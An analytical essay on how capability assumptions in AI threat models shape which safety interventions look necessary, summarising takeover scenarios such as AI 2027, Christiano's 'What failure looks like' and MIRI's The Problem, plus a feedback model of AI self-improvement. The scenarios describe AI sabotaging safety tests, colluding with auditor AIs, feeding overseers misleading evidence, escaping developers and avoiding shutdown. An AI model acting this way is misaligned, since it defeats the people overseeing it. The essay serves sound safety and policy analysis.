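# How capability assumptions in AI threat models decide which safety interventions look necessary

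## What a threat model assumes and how it leads to an intervention

An AI threat model is an account of how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. It specifies who acts, with what capabilities, and by what steps. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A threat model need not be a prediction. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares threat modeling to NASA's preparation for a space mission, where engineers look for failures plausible enough to guard against without having to show that any will occur. *Threat models*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, credits Rohin Shah with dividing the ideal threat model into two parts. A development model explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and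 a risk model explains how that AI then leads to the catastrophe.

Researchers use threat models to decide what to work on. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey, assessed each one by whether it helped people choose between projects in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Governments and companies also have to choose, from a wider range of interventions, which include any technical, corporate or political measure for preventing the catastrophe.

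Published threat models point to very different interventions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then quickly surpasses people. That month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change the world at the pace of electricity or the internet. The two teams later compared their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned (pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend) and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. But the *AI 2027* team expects such limits to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it regards solving alignment as extremely important for the strongest systems. Narayanan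 and Kapoor think alignment is helpful and expect other limits to remain useful. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes the main dispute to a single premise, that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement strong enough to make every argument about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

That premise is a capability assumption, meaning a claim inside a threat model about what AI can do, how soon, or how quickly it improves. Speakers often leave such claims out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI that guests had voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. The arguments for 76 percent of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Where guests contradicted each other on existential risk, about two thirds of the underlying disagreements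 concerned causes and forecasts, and only 11 percent concerned values. Podcast talk is looser than a written scenario, and the language models had to infer the missing premises, so the figures are a rough guide to the published literature. In one of the paper's examples, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues found three root disagreements between them. One of these, over whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, led to four further disagreements.

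Bales states the three premises his threat model depends on: no single actor comes to dominate the world, change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and no AI agent has insatiable goals. He then asks whether disinformation, proliferating weapons, unemployment and other harms could still combine into a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts his premises has little reason to prepare an emergency response to one runaway system, since the premises exclude such a system. In *Solving the Right Problem*, the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute warn that researchers and policymakers may be working from different or unexamined threat models, which makes it harder for them to agree on priorities.

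### Three assumptions and what each one settles

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The faster versions generally rely on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and compresses years of progress into months or less. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff of eighteen months at full speed, counted from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering. Some writers measure takeoff by the economy instead. In 2018 the alignment researcher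 Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The two measures give different results if a laboratory makes rapid progress before it releases anything.

Takeoff speed only indirectly determines how much time people have to respond. They have only the warning time, which runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If a company kept its progress secret, a two-year takeoff could leave only two months of warning.

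How power is acquired determines whom a safety measure must restrain. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five groups, according to who intended to kill: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or no one. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, calls for restraints on the AI. Those restraints do little to stop a general or chief executive who commands a perfectly obedient system. The number of contenders also matters, because in some threat models one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals combined.

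Whether takeoff is fast and whether it hands power to a single winner are separate assumptions. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* maps the views of several well-known writers, and describes both Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AI could cause extinction, as expecting an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expects one or a few systems to get ahead of the rest, while Christiano expects many comparable systems, because progress could speed up everywhere at once.

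The technological ceiling is the limit that physics, materials, experiments or human defences place on what even a very capable AI can achieve. It determines whether defence can work. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that the ceiling on sudden physical invention is low, because choosing better experiments does not make each one run faster. If that is right, society has time to build resilience, the ability to absorb, resist and recover from harmful uses of AI. If a superintelligence could design an unstoppable weapon and have it made within days, resilience would help little, and preventive measures would have to be in place before such an AI exists. The ceiling may also differ between domains. Luuk concedes that the delay is shorter where trial and error is purely digital, as in hacking.

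### Four families of intervention

A pivotal act is one action by one actor that permanently stops others from building dangerous AI. For example, a developer could attempt one by using its own advanced system to disable every rival's specialised chips. Because the act does not require the consent of the people it stops, it appeals to those who expect agreement to come too late.

Monitoring means observing models, developers or computing sites to notice danger in time to respond. It can prevent harm only if someone has the authority and the means to act on the findings.

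Control means limits and oversight that keep an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. A company exercises control when it denies a model access to the internet, requires human approval for risky steps, or has a second model check the first one's work. (Luuk uses the word differently, for the range of actions open to the AI itself.)

Governance means rules, institutions and agreements that bind developers and states, from a reporting law to a treaty that caps computing power. It is generally slow to set up, but it can apply to actors that no single company can restrain.

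Within a given threat model, an intervention is necessary if the catastrophe is likely without it, optional if it helps but something else could replace it, and futile if it cannot work. The label therefore depends on the threat model as well as the intervention. *AI 2027*, for example, treats control as useful with today's systems but close to futile with a superintelligence.

### Ten years or ten weeks

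Suppose a company catches its newest AI sabotaging a safety test. Rival companies are a few months behind. The AI is misaligned but cannot yet do serious harm. Its successors will have the same goals unless someone corrects them, and they will eventually be able to do serious harm. In one version of this scenario, they reach that capability in ten years, and in the other, they reach it in ten weeks. Everything else is the same on the first day, including the goals, the eventual capability, the staff and the laws.

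| Intervention | Ten years | Ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Yearly tests give about ten chances to spot trouble and check a repair | A yearly test has about one chance in five of falling inside the period, so monitoring has to be continuous |
| Control | Optional at first; it adds safety while researchers look for a lasting repair | Necessary; the company can cut the system's access the same day |
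| Governance that starts after the discovery | Necessary, since the company cannot bind its rivals | Futile in most countries; the law would arrive too late |
| Governance already in place | Optional; legislators can still write and amend rules | Necessary; somebody needs existing authority to halt the rivals too |
| Pivotal act | Hard to justify while slower measures remain open | Tempting, if no authority can halt the rivals |

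With ten years, the sensible response is to investigate, legislate, negotiate and correct mistakes along the way. A bad law in the second year leaves eight years to fix it. With ten weeks to deal with the same danger, the sensible response is to stop the training run, restrict or switch off the system, guard the files that contain it against theft, and invoke whatever emergency powers exist. The same treaty or inspectorate can be necessary or futile depending on whether people set it up before the sign appeared, so a belief in fast takeoff often leads to calls for early rules and seldom to indifference about rules. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude, in a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, that yearly monitoring assessments would come too late to guide decisions if AI becomes transformative before the end of the decade.

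The example may make the longer period look safer than it would be, because all of the danger comes at the end. Real systems may be dangerous before then. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates that a constant hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. At that rate, ten weeks would carry a risk of roughly 2 percent, and ten years a risk of about 70 percent. Slower development is safer only if people use the time to reduce the monthly hazard. In the paper's model, safety research can do this, because a slower developer spends more months at each level of capability but reaches each level knowing more about how to make it safe.

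### Takeoff speed and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, which here is the start of takeoff. Takeoff speed refers to how long takeoff lasts. A takeoff could begin next year and last a decade, or begin in 2040 and last ten weeks. The two are easy to confuse because people use "timelines" for so many things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the time until an AI with particular capabilities exists, the time until AI has taken over AI research, and the time until the point of no return.

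Sometimes one number combines both quantities. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Superintelligence that soon would require both an early start and a short path. In another interview that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives around 20 percent to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's lower figure could in principle reflect a later start, a slower process, or both. Both still agree that civilisation needs a plan that makes sense, so different forecasts do not always lead to different advice.

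The distinction matters for policy because a late start and a slow takeoff provide time that is useful in different ways. Extra years before takeoff help only those who prepare for a danger they cannot yet observe, while extra years during takeoff let researchers test their methods on very capable systems and let governments react to visible events. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise calls a slower takeoff easier to make safe. A passage of the same statement, reproduced on LessWrong in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, also favours short timelines combined with a slow takeoff, on the grounds that an early start makes coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely. Someone who doubts that an early start has these effects has no reason to welcome one. Mowshowitz says a plan should not depend on having more time than 2027 allows, and should not fail if the crucial events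 come later.

### Capability and motive

Capability is what an AI could do. Motive is whether it would want to. Luuk separates them by breaking a fast catastrophe into a chain of conditions:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into power to act on the world.
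5. Knowledge and power together are enough for a catastrophe.
6. Someone or something misuses them quickly.

The catastrophe follows if all the conditions hold, though the third applies only where knowledge is missing. Preventing any one of them blocks this particular route to catastrophe. Only the last condition concerns motive. Luuk assumes it holds and asks whether the others are plausible.

Optimists in public debate tend to use both kinds of argument. In the catalogue that Koçak and colleagues compiled, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a claim about capability. The catalogue also includes arguments that AI lacks the drives that would make it want to do harm, because it is designed and not evolved. A person who accepts only the argument from drives may worry less about AI takeover, but still has good reason to worry about an ambitious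 human using the same AI.

Holding motive fixed wherever possible makes it easier to see what capability contributes. This means assuming an AI that would take power if it could, or a group of people who would use AI to do so, and varying only how fast this could happen, by what route and against what obstacles. Motive and capability can never be fully separated, however. A longer takeoff gives researchers more opportunities to correct an AI's goals, so a change in speed can also change motive. And when Bales rules out insatiable agents, he assumes something about both what AI systems will want and how unexpected their strategies will be.

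## Published scenarios and what each assumes about AI

Writers who describe how AI could take power from people usually present a sequence of events and rarely list their assumptions. In 2021, Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven of these scenarios in two posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They defined a takeover as any outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition includes both a violent seizure of power and a society gradually handing its decisions to machines.

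Clarke and Martin first sorted the scenarios by speed, by whether one AI takes over or many do, and by how the AI came to have the wrong goals. A scenario counts as fast if capabilities jump over a very short period, well beyond what past progress would suggest. Wrong goals can come from the developers, who might succeed in training an AI to maximise production. They can also arise during training, when an AI might acquire an unrelated goal such as avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios combine speed and the number of winners in less familiar ways. In Andrew Critch's "flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth between them. In Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" scenario, AI improves without any sudden jump, but one project gets far enough ahead to defeat everyone else.

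The second post covers factors in the world around the AI. One is competitive pressure, the strength of the incentives to keep deploying AI despite its dangers. Another is takeover capability, how powerful the AI must be to take over from its starting position. Clarke and Martin also consider the "hackability" of alignment, which is how easily people can correct misbehaviour with small repairs, such as better sensors or adjusted training rewards.

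They found that the more capable an author assumes the AI is, the less the author has to explain why people fail to stop it. In a fast scenario, the AI becomes unstoppable before anyone can react, so the author doesn't need to explain why nobody did. But the AI must be able to beat the whole world from a weak starting position. In a slow scenario, people live with misaligned systems for years and may see accidents along the way, so the author has to explain why companies and governments keep deploying the systems. The usual explanation is competition. The AI can be less capable in a slow scenario because it already has money, factories and perhaps drones by the time it turns on people.

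It is hard to say whether competition could be that strong. Clarke and Martin offer two conflicting precedents. States did not use nuclear weapons in every war where they might have brought a temporary advantage, which suggests that people can refrain from using a technology they know is catastrophic. But emissions continued long after scientists agreed that the climate was warming, because the benefits were immediate and the harms were shared by everyone.

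Clarke and Martin think small repairs to AI systems are most dangerous when they work only some of the time. If repairs always work, people can keep patching until AI is safe, and if they never work, accidents accumulate early and may frighten governments into stopping. In one of the seven scenarios, an AI that runs a factory colludes with the AI that audits it to report revenue that does not exist. People respond with more sensors and better rewards. The repairs hold for a while and people trust the systems with more decisions, until the AI is capable enough to control what the sensors show. A long record of successful repairs is therefore weak evidence that the next one will work on a much stronger system.

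Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, respondents gave 16 percent to a sudden superintelligence, 18 percent to the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, 16 percent to the second part, and 26 percent to war and misuse combined. By these estimates, a policy that worked against only one of the three takeover scenarios would address less than a fifth of the risk.

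### The brain in a box

Clarke and Martin call the "brain in a box" the classic scenario, the one most people remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In it, one AI rapidly becomes superintelligent at every task while the rest of the world looks much as it does today. Nobody has yet put AI in charge of factories or armies, so this one starts with almost no resources. It may break out of its developer's computers or persuade someone to let it out. The developer may also release it deliberately, for profit or because the danger is not apparent. After this rapid improvement, known as an intelligence explosion, people can no longer stop the AI.

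An AI in this position would need extraordinary abilities. Hacking and persuasion might let it use other people's equipment, but in *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how it could acquire its own. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a microscopic factory that can build more advanced machines. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI could do, so a flaw in the recipe would not refute his argument. The recipe still requires a very high technological ceiling, and the AI would have to design a kind of working machine that nobody has built, with few experiments and without attracting attention.

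The "brain in a box" is a type of story with no single author, so it comes with no recommendation. Its assumptions still rule out many interventions. People have no time to learn from experience and correct the AI, and if the system can escape, its developer may not get to decide whether to release it. Competition matters mainly before the AI exists, when it may tempt a developer to hurry. Under these assumptions, the safest time to intervene is before anyone builds the AI.

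### What failure looks like

Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 as an alternative to the picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly defeats humanity. The essay's two parts both assume that people have already deployed AI widely.

Part I is about goals that are easy to measure. Police can count reported crimes, so an AI can learn by trial and error to lower that number. Preventing crime is harder to train for, because some crimes go unreported and the AI can lower the count by discouraging complaints. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well society pursues the two kinds of goal. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and legislators would pass laws that only appear to solve problems. People would notice and fix such failures until the system became too complicated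 for them to understand. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. Researchers now call this kind of slow loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

In Part II, some AI systems want influence for their own purposes. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that wants influence has good reason to score well. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, they also reward the ability to seem trustworthy. Christiano does not claim to know how often this would happen. Training changes a model gradually, so the model might settle on roughly the right goals before it can seek influence effectively.

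Systems of this sort would at first be useful and look harmless. A few might fail visibly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to accept an expensive remedy. Eventually society would depend on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack could then start a chain of failures that leaves behind AI systems too sophisticated for people to remove. In a quieter version, military leaders would give an order and their machines would ignore it.

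Both parts of this scenario require AI that is good enough at running companies, public services and armed forces that people come to depend on it, but neither requires exotic technology. People hand over most of the power voluntarily, and they may lose the ability to take it back long before any violence. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a society that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. Those employees could then prevent people from reversing the change.

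The essay is vague about speed. Christiano is worried even if people have several years, and says that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the stereotype of AI catastrophe, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory. He is more explicit in the comments, where the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers would think no robot armies take over, and cited a Vox article that had made this mistake. Christiano agreed that the end state had been unclear. He said a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after people had lost their last chance to prevent it, because AI capable of catastrophe would probably arrive shortly before a period of explosive technological change. The scenario therefore starts slowly but may end very fast, though someone who read only the essay could easily conclude that there would be decades to repair the damage.

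Christiano's essay describes what happens if people fail to solve alignment, so it mainly supports research on that problem. It offers no policy programme, though it mentions a large effort to reduce society's dependence on fragile machines, which Christiano expects would be costly. In the replies, Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

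### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues are far more specific in *AI 2027*. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI.

AI 2027 assumes that AI makes research at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 4 times as fast in March 2027, when AI can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer. The multiplier reaches 10 by June and about 50 by September, when OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. Research speeds up only fiftyfold because the company does not have enough computing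 power for all the experiments.

In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and, if nobody slows down, reaches superintelligence nine months later, in December. They considered it plausible that the changes they place in 2027 would happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Agent-4 is misaligned, and OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect this. When they add random noise to the model, it does better at some alignment research, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

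In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. It wins the committee's confidence with convincing but misleading evidence, then becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. By December 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but it works within existing institutions because people might still switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

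Extinction comes about two and a half years after the point of no return, and for much of that time the AI still depends on human workers and suppliers. The United States and China fear each other, so they let AI direct the construction of new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The AI waits until it has enough robots, then uses a biological weapon in mid-2030.

The race ending does not fit neatly into Clarke and Martin's trade-off, because takeoff is fast but AI acquires much of its power from competing governments that give it away, as in the slow scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore have to assume strong competition as well as rapid progress. Assuming competition lets them assume a less capable AI, which needs superhuman persuasion, robots and engineered diseases but not the ability to conquer the world from a single computer.

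The slowdown ending starts from the same evidence, but the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their memories and has outside researchers question the copies separately. The copies can't coordinate their answers and contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its plans. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the American government closes down competing projects and raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

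In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers have an aligned model by January 2028, and superintelligence arrives in April, only four months later than in the race ending. This delay is enough because people can once again read the AI's reasoning, and because researchers with powerful AI to help them can solve alignment within months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* accepts the race ending as the only realistic path and objects that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. Even in the slowdown ending, a small committee controls superintelligence, and some of its members have considered using it to take over the world.

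Readable reasoning also matters before the endings of *AI 2027* diverge. From March 2027, OpenBrain's models think in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people find hard to interpret. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would have been more optimistic. Whether monitoring can work therefore depends partly on what a scenario assumes about how AI thinks, separately from how fast it improves.

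Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy and explicitly declined to recommend either ending. But in July 2026, Larsen and other researchers called for an international agreement and a verified slowdown that would spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Their proposal would slow takeoff itself, whereas most interventions try to cope with whatever speed occurs.

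The scenario's precise dates are uncertain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that each added detail made it less likely to come true exactly. When they began writing, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast. By publication, the team considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, and Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

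### The Problem and the story of Sable

MIRI's *The Problem*, posted in February 2025, is an argument rather than a story. MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, and that current methods will almost certainly give it the wrong ones. Such an AI would seek resources and try to prevent interference, whatever its final goal. MIRI concludes that it would therefore have both a reason and the means to remove humanity, or would destroy our environment as a side effect of its projects.

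To show what those means might be, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI admits that they could not develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but it expects them to need fewer experiments. Designers of space probes already plan carefully and run simulations because every real test is slow and expensive. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could treat all engineering this way, and could work with microbes or tiny machines that allow faster experiments than human-sized equipment.

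Much of the argument depends on this reply, because Luuk's case for a low technological ceiling is based on experiments being slow. MIRI doesn't estimate how much time planning could save. The space probe comparison is imperfect because engineers design probes using physics that scientists have tested for centuries, while a new kind of self-replicating machine might depend on details that nobody has measured.

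MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions, or make itself indispensable, until it can win decisively. It could prepare several attacks at once and would need only one to succeed. Self-replicating machinery could then make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. MIRI does not say how long takeoff would last, but it expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, partly because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. MIRI also notes that computers have rapidly overtaken people at some tasks without this feedback loop. In Go, for example, AI went from never beating professionals to never losing to them in about a year.

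MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe to continue. The immediate priority would be an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects or impose a general ban. Governments would need to know who is developing advanced AI, track the necessary hardware and confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites. A halt by one cautious company, or by the United States and a few allies, would leave everyone else free to continue.

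Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book also tells a story in which Galvanic, a fictional company, trains an AI named Sable and sets it to work on a large collection of math problems. Sable escapes and expands its influence before it becomes superintelligent, and a pandemic strikes the world in several waves. AI in Context, which adapted the story as a video, notes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable has some abilities that the most powerful models of the time lacked. One is reasoning in numerical vectors instead of ordinary language, which closely resembles the neuralese in *AI 2027*.

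The story's pace is a poor guide to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. On the book's website, under the heading *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped from Sable's first appearance to superintelligence. They consider this entirely plausible but thought it would feel less believable in fiction. Critics still dispute how far the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff.

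### Stated and inferred assumptions

Some scenarios state their assumptions explicitly. One scenario in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* assumes that businesses take years to adopt AI and that private investors stop funding huge training facilities. *AI 2027* is also unusually open about its dates, research speeds and computing power, but its assumptions about defence are harder to find. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes that biological weapons could kill nearly everyone so easily, and asks what would happen if both sides had powerful AI. *AI 2027*'s race ending works only if the defenders have no AI advising them, or have one that is inferior or working for the attacker.

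In *The Problem*, MIRI states a minimum capability and acknowledges that experiments are a bottleneck, but readers have to infer how long takeoff lasts. *What failure looks like* explicitly assumes wide deployment but mostly implies how strong competition is, through remarks such as the one about countries falling behind when they slow down. Clarke and Martin had to reconstruct most of the assumptions for the brain-in-a-box scenario, and they warned that their interpretations of other people's scenarios could be wrong.

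In two of these scenarios, a reader who judged takeoff speed from the plot alone would expect more time to respond than the writers do. Christiano left the explosive ending in the background so that his essay would make sense to people with different views about it. Yudkowsky and Soares slowed their story down to make it believable.

The table gives the capability and competition assumptions of each scenario. An asterisk marks an assumption that readers have to infer.

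| Scenario | Takeoff speed | How AI gains power | Technology | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump, too fast for correction | Escape or release, then victory from a weak start | Hacking and persuasion*; molecular machines in Yudkowsky's version | Not essential* |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Several years, with a rapid end | People delegate decisions until they cannot take them back | Widespread automation | Strong* |
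| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Several years, with a rapid end | People delegate power, then many systems fail together | Automated companies, governments and armies | Strong* |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About nine months | AI wins officials' trust, then directs industry | Superhuman persuasion, robots and biological weapons; weak defences* | Strong, especially between the United States and China |
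| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | About thirteen months | A human committee keeps control of the American AI | Robots and AI with readable reasoning | Strong, though American projects merge |
| *The Problem* | Fast*, with no stated length | AI hides or becomes indispensable, then strikes | Self-replicating machines or microbes; few slow experiments | Other developers continue if one stops |
| The Sable story | Slower than its authors think it could be | AI escapes and expands before it is superintelligent | Reasoning that people cannot read; a pandemic | Not essential* |

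## What determines takeoff speed

The fastest published takeoff scenarios depend on AI that improves AI. Better AI does more research, which speeds up progress, but each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work to find. Economists have long used a short equation to describe these opposing effects in ordinary research, and it applies to AI with few changes.

### The feedback model

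Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. Let R be research effort. The model gives the growth rate of S, as a proportion of its current level:

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up growth. At λ = 1, doubling the effort makes software grow twice as fast. In practice λ is probably lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.8, the same effort produces about 43 percent less growth once S has doubled.

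As long as people do the research, research effort R depends on hiring and budgets. Software keeps growing steadily only if effort rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, and then each doubling of effort produces λ/β doublings of software. Forecasters call this ratio r.

Suppose AI does all the research and nobody adds hardware. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to S. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^λ · S^(−β) = S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only if λ > β, which means r > 1. Each doubling of software doubles the research effort, which produces r more doublings of software.

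Small differences in r have large effects. If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If β is 1.25 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | Under 1 month | 3 months | 14 months |
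| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 17 months | 30 months | 6 years |

If r stayed at 1.25 forever, the doubling times would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 23 months. Software can't improve without limit, so the model must break down at some point. The size of an explosion depends on how much room for improvement remains when it starts, which the equation doesn't include.

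The value of r also doesn't determine the pace. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is again 1.25, but each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the last. Progress that slows down can still be very fast if it starts fast. If the first doubling took two weeks instead of three months, ten doublings at r = 0.8 would take about a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if progress doesn't accelerate afterwards, and doubts that society could handle even that.

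### Experiments as well as ideas

The model so far covers only the thinking involved in research, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If AI supplies unlimited labour while the number of chips stays the same, a laboratory may have far more good ideas than it can test.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory would change its ratio of labour to compute if their relative price changed by 1 percent. At an elasticity of zero, research needs the two in a fixed ratio, like drivers and taxis, so extra labour is useless without extra compute. At high values, cleverer researchers can get by with fewer experiments. The next table shows how total research effort changes when labour grows and compute does not, using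 the usual formula with equal weights on both.

| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Effort × 1.8 | Effort × 2.0 | Never more than × 2 |
| 1 | Effort × 3.2 | Effort × 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | Effort × 4.3 | Effort × 30 | No ceiling |

An elasticity below 1 always puts a ceiling on effort. Once effort reaches it, further software gains no longer add to effort while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows whatever the value of r. But the ceiling can be high. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a compute weight of one tenth instead of one half, effort can rise tenfold before it stops, and a great deal could happen before then.

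Even an elasticity of exactly 1 raises the value of r needed for an explosion. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If only labour grows with S, then λ in effect falls from 1 to 0.55. With β = 0.8, the growth rate is then proportional to S^(−0.25), so each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last. The r = 1.25 case, which looked explosive, therefore behaves like the r = 0.8 case once compute is a separate input. Under these weights, r would have to exceed about 1.8 for an explosion.

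One reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments and the effective compute for experiments grows with S. This works for experiments that researchers can shrink, but not if the important discoveries show up only in very large training runs. Davidson counts such scale-dependent algorithms among the reasons progress on fixed hardware might be much slower.

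### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Arguments about r and elasticity long had to rely on indirect data. In 2026, staff of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the loop while working at Anthropic, a leading AI company, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

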